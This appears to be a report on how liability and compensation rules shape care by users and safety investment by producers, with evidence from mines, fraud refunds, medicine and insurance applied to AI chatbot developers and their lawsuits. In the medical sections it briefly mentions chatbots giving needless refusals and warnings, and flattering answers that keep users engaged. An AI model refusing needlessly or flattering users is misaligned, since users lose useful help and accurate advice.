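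Mine owners now paid for more accidents, so they also had more reason to prevent them, but they couldn't prevent roof falls cheaply. Each miner worked in his own part of the mine, where conditions kept changing, and a supervisor might need a whole day to visit sixty men. In a factory, a foreman could see sixty men in two hours, and the owner could put guards on the machines. James Chelius, another economist, found that deaths from machinery fell under the new laws, though a later reanalysis by David Buffum found smaller effects, some of which could have been zero. The same kind of law may therefore have increased deaths where workers controlled most of the risk and reduced them where employers did.

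In modern workplaces, the effect on employers seems to outweigh the effect on workers. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. It estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, because higher insurance premiums give employers a reason to improve safety. This is a net figure, so workers may still have taken less care, with employers preventing more deaths than this caused. Most modern studies also find more non-fatal injuries when benefits are more generous, although some of the increase may come from workers reporting injuries they would once have ignored.

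### Customers tricked into paying a fraudster

In Britain, fraudsters often persuade people to transfer money to them, for example by posing as a bank or selling goods that don't exist. Bankers call this authorised push payment fraud, because the customer approves the payment. Before October 2024, many victims relied on a voluntary code to get their money back. Since then, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims for domestic transfers, up to £85,000 a claim.

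The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it normally each pay half of the loss, even though the receiving firm may never have dealt with the victim. Either firm might have prevented the loss, since the sending firm can question an unusual payment and the receiving firm can notice an account that fraudsters are using.

Under the *consumer standard of caution*, customers must take notice of relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to involve the police if necessary. But according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, a firm can refuse to pay only if the customer was grossly negligent. A firm can also deduct up to £100 from a claim. The British rule is much more generous to customers than comparative negligence. A customer who was 30% at fault for losing £10,000 would recover £7,000 under comparative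 negligence, but at least £9,900 under the British rule if her carelessness wasn't gross.

If compensation makes people careless, the effect should be visible under a rule like this. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reports that firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams (PSR, 2026). Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. The number of claims rose during the first 13 months and then levelled off.

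Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, counts scams by when they happened rather than when firms settled the claims. The table compares its approximate figures for 2023 with those for the period after the rule. For the reimbursement rate, the "before" column also includes part of 2024.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
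| Monthly value of domestic scams, with 2023 set at 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Scam payments per month | 40,000 | 35,000 |
| Share of all domestic scam losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover | £21m | £60m |
| Yearly losses on transfers to crypto exchanges, which the rule doesn't cover | £59m | £153m |

The reimbursement rate in the table is lower than the PSR's 88% because it includes losses that the rule doesn't cover. The fall in the value of domestic scams comes to about £73 million a year. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. It also didn't find many people inventing scams to get a refund. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, although a few suspected more cases than they could prove.

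But the rejection rate is a weak measure of care. A customer who starts skimming warnings may become more likely to fall for a scam without being grossly negligent. Firms also told Frontier Economics that the gross negligence standard was hard to use even when they thought someone had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims under it, while others never used it. Firms must also make allowances for vulnerable customers, whom some firms identified in 2% of claims and others in 38%.

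Many customers don't know about the rule either. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% had heard of it. PSR (2025) surveyed victims and found that about half of those who received no reimbursement had never tried to get it, mostly because they didn't know they could. People who don't know they would get their money back have no reason to become careless. If the 24% who knew had previously been typical customers, and carelessness then raised their losses by a fifth, total losses would rise by about 5%, which better fraud detection could easily hide.

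The change was also smaller than it sounds, because firms were already repaying 54% of losses. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, Frontier Economics had no unaffected customers to compare with. Its data cover only the first year, so they miss investment scams that victims discover much later.

Losses rose most on payments that the rule doesn't protect. If refunds were making people careless, the effect should be clearest in domestic transfers. But this isn't strong evidence that customers stayed careful, since criminals may have moved to payments that banks watch less closely, and crypto scams were growing before the rule began. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the PSR planned to consult in December 2026 on making outcomes more consistent. If the PSR also makes the rule better known, later data will be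 a better test of moral hazard.

### Would chatbot users check less?

Users who ask about their health risk something that money can't fully replace, so compensation is less likely to make them careless than it is for users who risk only money. In the pharmacist example from the start of the report, a phone call takes 20 dollars' worth of time and prevents an expected loss of 100 dollars. A user who expects compensation to cover half of any loss would still avoid an expected loss of 50 dollars by spending 20 dollars' worth of time on the call. She would stop calling only if compensation covered more than 80% of her loss.

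Other checks are less clearly worth making. In the worked example, once the developer has taken care, a check that costs 4 dollars prevents 6 dollars of harm. A user would stop checking if she expected to be compensated for more than a third of her loss, whether or not she had been careful. Moral hazard should therefore eliminate the checks that are barely worth making long before it affects those most likely to save a life.

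An injured user also can't count on winning. She has to find a lawyer, prove that the advice caused her injury and perhaps wait for years. If she has a one-in-five chance of winning and the award would cover half her loss, she would recover a tenth of it on average. Claiming is much easier for British fraud victims, since firms settle 82% of claims within five working days.

The idea that moral hazard is weaker for bodily harm is plausible, but the studies only partly support it. The best evidence is the 2008 version of the aircraft study, in which minor accidents fell and serious ones didn't. Pilots already had strong reason to avoid a serious crash, whoever would pay for it. Similarly, in modern workplaces, generous benefits are linked to more non-fatal injuries but fewer deaths. That difference could come from employers rather than workers, though, because employers may have concentrated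 on preventing deaths, which cost them more.

The coal mines are the clearest evidence against the idea that fear of injury keeps people careful when someone else pays. Miners risked being crushed, yet more of them died when compensation improved. Cohen and Dehejia's results suggest that drivers' concern for their own safety wasn't enough to keep them careful either. They contrast these results with a study of seat-belt laws, which found no sign that drivers took more risks when belts protected them. If fear of injury were the main reason for driving carefully, seat belts should encourage risk-taking at least as much as insurance does. The idea also fits British fraud victims poorly. Their losses are purely financial and firms repay most of them, so they should become less careful, but nobody has found a clear decline in care.

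One explanation is that people who take a risk don't choose how serious the injury will be. A miner who skips a roof prop might get a bruise or might die, and he knows that on most days nothing will happen. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about dizziness without calling a doctor faces much the same uncertainty. It may matter more whether people know they would be compensated and whether they gain something by taking the risk. Miners earned more by hurrying, and aircraft owners had followed the 1994 law closely. But most bank customers didn't know about the British rule, and they had nothing to gain from being tricked.

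Like the bank customers, most chatbot users probably know little about who is liable, since few people look up liability law before asking about a rash. They do gain by not checking the advice, but often only a few minutes. Someone who would have to pay several hundred dollars to see a doctor gains much more, but may skip the visit whether or not the developer is liable. Nothing in the accounts of the 2026 lawsuits suggests that Bowen Wan, Scott Winters or Sam Nelson took risks because they expected OpenAI to pay.

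How much harm the developer can prevent also matters. In the worked example, even if developer liability made every user stop checking, the total cost would be 11 dollars a question, compared with 14 if every user checked and the developer did nothing. The developer is then in a similar position to the factory employers, who could fit a guard. But suppose the developer's 3-dollar precaution prevented only 4 of the 20 dollars of harm, because most of the danger came from facts that users kept to themselves. If users stopped checking, the total would be 19 dollars instead of 14, and making the developer pay would be a mistake, as it may have been for some coal mine accidents. A chatbot does have an advantage over a mine supervisor, because it takes part in every conversation and can easily ask about those facts.

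Moral hazard is therefore a weak reason to excuse developers from paying for serious injuries, though it probably has some effect. It is a better reason to limit compensation for small financial losses, because repayment could cover them in full and a second opinion costs a noticeable fraction of the amount at stake. A developer could test this fairly easily by promising a random group of users that it would repay losses caused by its advice on leases or taxes. It would need to make sure they understood the promise, then compare how often they and other users asked a professional before acting.

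## Do producers invest more in safety when they are liable?

In the worked example, a strictly liable developer spends $3 per question on care because this saves it at least $8 in damages. A real company can also reduce what it owes by turning away risky customers or stopping sales of the product, and a company close to bankruptcy may do none of these things.

Nobody seems to have measured how liability changes what AI companies spend on safety. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors and medical device makers, because American states have often changed the rules for suing them.

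### Extra tests for heart patients

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Over that period, some states passed laws that directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages. In those states, medical spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. The extra care that doctors gave because they feared lawsuits, known as *defensive medicine*, apparently did little for patients.

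*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the savings were larger for patients with ischaemic heart disease than for those who had had a heart attack. Ischaemic disease is less severe, so doctors have more discretion over how intensively to treat it.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a similar effect in the US military. Soldiers on active duty can't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and so can soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere, which helped separate the effect of immunity from differences between patients. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5% without measurably harming patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors also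 still have superiors to answer to and professional reputations to protect, even when they can't be sued.

Defensive medicine costs the doctor little because an insurer pays for the extra test. Similarly, a chatbot's needless refusals and warnings mostly hurt users who don't get a useful answer, rather than the developer. Liability is less likely to make developers overuse precautions they have to pay for themselves, such as having a second model check each answer.

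### Caesareans and complications

Reducing doctors' liability seems to have made childbirth care worse. In *First Do No Harm?* (2006, published 2008), Currie and MacLeod used birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their liability laws. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, allowing for each state's trend.

Caps on compensation for pain and suffering raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5% and the rate of preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%. In states that limited joint and several liability, caesareans fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a breech birth, which suggests that doctors' behaviour had changed. The reforms had no detectable effect on newborns' health scores.

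Currie and MacLeod point to doctors' fees to explain the effect of caps. Doctors earned about twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and the operation took less of their time. It also carries risks, so the threat of a lawsuit discouraged doctors from operating unnecessarily, and caps weakened that threat.

The effect of the other reform is more surprising, since it also protects some defendants. Under the old rule, a doctor who was slightly at fault could have to pay the full award, including the share owed for other people's mistakes. The reform limited this liability to defendants who bore at least half of the fault. Currie and MacLeod argue that this tied what doctors paid more closely to how careful they had been.

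A similar rule could help with AI. Suppose a $100,000 injury involves a developer and a bankrupt app company that built on the developer's model. Suppose also that juries find a careful developer 10% at fault in 40% of such cases, and a careless one 50% at fault in 80% of them. The table shows what the developer expects to pay for each injury.

| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer | Saved by being careful |
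|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 50% fault | $4,000 | $80,000 | $76,000 |
| Several liability only | $4,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 |

With these invented figures, the 50% threshold nearly doubles the reward for being careful. It would be worth considering as part of Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to extend joint and several liability to AI, but an injured user would then collect only $10,000, instead of $100,000, from a developer found 10% at fault.

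The childbirth results for joint and several liability are stronger than those for caps. States often passed both reforms together, and Currie and MacLeod warn that studying caps alone can be quite misleading. The effect of caps on complications also became less certain when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. But doctors performed fewer caesareans in the year before a court struck down a cap. This fits the theory well, because patients injured that year would be able to sue without the cap.

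Research on hospitals also suggests that liability improves safety. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found evidence that some non-fatal safety problems became more common after states capped damages.

The heart and childbirth studies are compatible because the effect of liability depends on what doctors would otherwise do. Liability encouraged extra tests that did heart patients little good, and discouraged profitable operations that put mothers at risk. Similarly, a developer may profit from agreeable answers that keep people using its chatbot if it isn't liable, but liability may lead it to refuse too many questions.

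### Research spending and new products

Liability might also affect whether companies develop safer products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high costs lowered it. Liability was linked more strongly to product research than to research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over product design.

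This comparison can't easily separate cause from effect, because companies with novel products spend more on research, and those products may also attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) grants that causality is hard to sort out, and reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs.

By then he had become doubtful that American product liability improves safety overall. He argues that large and unpredictable awards make it hard for companies to tell which precautions are worth taking. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that laws limiting liability prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting road deaths. One possible reason is that lower liability made medicines and medical care cheaper. The estimate covers several kinds of reform and accident, so it doesn't show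 how any particular product became safer.

In 2017 the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who are less afraid of lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, so its makers have less reason to invent it. A hospital that is liable for mistakes by its AI may likewise pay more for a reliable model, provided it can tell which models are reliable.

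In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) then studied how lawsuits affected 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. In years without litigation, a company had a 37% chance of seeking approval for a new device in the product categories that attracted lawsuits. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, this chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The decline was about half as large for competitors in the same category. The sued companies didn't slow down in other categories, and they recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

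Patenting did not slow, and a larger share of the patents concerned safety. Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation had fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so lower sales could explain some of the improvement.

They suspect that companies delay new products partly because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. This could matter for AI developers too. California courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases. The families suing OpenAI might therefore be able to use its later safety updates against it, though this risk hasn't stopped the company from releasing new models since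 the lawsuits began.

Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems with their devices to a database that the public couldn't see, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo also found that public reports about a device made lawsuits more likely, but these hidden reports did not. Companies therefore had less reason to fear lawsuits over problems that outsiders couldn't discover. Most of the evidence about harmful AI advice is in private conversations, so liability may be a weak incentive until there is some public record of injuries.

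### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also drive suppliers out of a market. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the material. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits, and suppliers began refusing to sell to implant makers of every kind.

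Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that faults in those products wouldn't distort the result. Patents for other implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Implants were only a small part of the suppliers' business, so the suppliers' own innovation did not decline, as Galasso and Luo (2022) confirm in the published version.

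In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. The 2019 draft estimates the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where large companies supply many start-ups that couldn't pay a large damages award. Suppose a health app earns the developer of its model $50,000 a year in profit but exposes it to a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $100 million. The developer expects to lose $50,000 a year on the app, so it will stop supplying the model, even if the app prevents more injuries than it causes.

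However, DuPont sold a general-purpose material and had told device makers that testing the implants was their responsibility. An AI developer has much more control, because it can train its model to ask about other medicines or recognise an emergency. An exemption as broad as the one for implant materials would therefore remove a useful incentive. A more sensible exemption would cover changes that the developer neither made nor could reasonably detect, such as an app company removing the developer's safeguards.

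### AI companies after the first lawsuits

Chatbot companies have made many safety changes since families began suing them. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Date | Change | Company's stated reason | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces tighter limits on content for minors and a notice after an hour of use | To make the app safer, especially for minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day over her son's death |
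| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls | To reduce teenagers' exposure to sensitive content | Two Texas families have just sued, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | To help families set rules suited to a teenager's age | The Raines' lawsuit, a warning from 44 attorneys general and a federal inquiry |
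| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | News reports and regulators' questions about how such chats affect teenagers | More lawsuits, a new California law and a bill in the US Senate |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins using age prediction widely | To protect teenagers while giving adults more freedom | California's law has just taken effect |
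| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Few people still chose it | Several lawsuits blame this model |

The timing makes it hard to believe that the lawsuits had no effect. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a description of its safeguards that referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". But almost every change also followed bad publicity or came when officials were asking questions. When Character.AI made its most drastic change, it mentioned reporters and regulators rather than lawsuits. Companies' stated reasons aren't very reliable either, because a company being sued has good reason not to admit that a lawsuit made it change a product.

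These pressures would be hard to separate even in principle. Much of the press coverage was about the lawsuits, and attorneys general can bring lawsuits of their own. California's new law, SB 243, is partly a safety regulation and partly a liability rule, because it requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and lets people injured by a violation sue for damages.

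Some changes also came before the lawsuits that seem to have prompted them. Character.AI had added a pop-up message about suicide prevention by the day Garcia sued, though her son had died eight months earlier and the company may have expected a lawsuit. OpenAI retired GPT-4o about three months before Sam Nelson's parents sued over it.

The coordinated group of cases against OpenAI nearly tripled in size between February and December 2026, but the company's results on self-harm tests did not improve steadily as lawsuits increased. The August model lost part of the gain made in June.

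The 2026 lawsuits about medical advice may eventually provide a better test, since most of the new chatbot rules concern children or suicide. If OpenAI becomes more careful when adults ask about tapering drugs, those rules are less likely to be the reason. The reason could still be commercial, because OpenAI sells health products and wants people to trust them. Internal documents might settle the question if they show that managers approved a safety measure because it could reduce the damages OpenAI would have to pay.

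### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Operating costs were probably the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting costs. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt.

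Character.ai says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for its platform was worth over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims. A hearing to approve both sales was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

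The company had asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A buyer on those terms would usually not have to pay for injuries that happened under the old owner. People with unpaid claims would share what is left of the sale money with other creditors, or collect from an insurer or another defendant. If $40 million remained for $200 million of equal-ranking claims, each claimant would receive 20 cents on the dollar. There is nothing in the court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed about what will happen to the lawsuits. Garcia and several other families had already settled with Character.AI and its co-defendant Google in January.

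Bankruptcy reduces the compensation that injured people receive, and the prospect of it can make a company less careful beforehand. A company with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*, even if the harm *H* is much larger. If *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm when it spends *x* on care, it will stop spending when

−*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1,

although the best level of care is the one where −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1.

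Negligence can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $4 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $25 million of expected harm. But under strict liability the company can lose only its own $50 million, so the programme would cut its expected loss by just $2.5 million, and the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if the programme amounts to due care and courts make no mistakes, buying it would free the company from liability. That would cut its expected loss by $5 million, so the company would buy it. If the programme cost $6 million, the company wouldn't buy it under either rule.

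Character.AI isn't clear proof that this happens in practice. It banned open-ended chats for minors while it was losing money, even though the ban must have driven users away. But a company that may run out of cash within a year has more reason to worry about next month's subscribers than about a verdict in three years. Regulators can act sooner, which may be why the company responded to them. Dozens of attorneys general also asked the bankruptcy court to make child safety and privacy conditions of any sale.

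Moving the unpaid liability to a larger company would restore some of the incentive to invest in safety, but that company could then withdraw, as the implant suppliers did. A legislature could instead require small AI companies to carry insurance.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance pays injured people when a company can't, but whether it makes the company more careful depends on how the insurance is priced. Suppose an app company with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A $30,000 precaution would halve that chance, preventing $50,000 of expected harm a year.

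| Insurance | What the precaution saves the company each year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | No |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | No |
| Full cover at a premium equal to expected harm | $50,000 | Yes |

The company wouldn't buy the last kind of policy voluntarily, because the premium would be at least $50,000, while it expects to lose only $10,000 a year if it buys no insurance and takes no care. The law or a customer such as a hospital would have to require it.

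Insurance premiums often don't reflect how careful the insured are. Currie and MacLeod note that American doctors pay premiums based on their speciality and region rather than their own record of claims. Doctors still fear lawsuits because of the stress, lost time and damage to their reputations. In workplaces, by contrast, employers' premiums seem to have encouraged safety. Premiums can also rise for reasons unrelated to risk. Viscusi describes how American insurers raised prices or refused cover in the mid-1980s, although products hadn't become noticeably more dangerous.

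AI risks are especially hard to price from past claims. Currie and MacLeod report that malpractice claims took an average of six years from injury to settlement. If AI claims take nearly as long, insurers will have good data only on models that developers retired years earlier. They would have to rely on safety tests instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety audit. But there seems to be little public information about how insurers price AI risks or how large a discount safer companies receive.

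Many insurers exclude these risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies normally protect a business when it injures somebody. By September thousands of them carried the exclusion, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked their cover.

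Other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of new AI exclusions too. For example, if a clinic's nurse repeats a chatbot's mistake and a doctor fails to notice it, the insurer could say that the injury arose out of AI, while the clinic could blame the doctor's ordinary negligence.

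An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy company more careful, because it has to pay for injuries itself. It has much less effect on a small app company that would go bankrupt, and it leaves that company's users without compensation. A business also can't respond to an exclusion it doesn't know about.

The largest developers can partly insure themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. A developer that pays claims from its own funds keeps the full incentive to prevent injuries, as long as it has enough money to pay for them.
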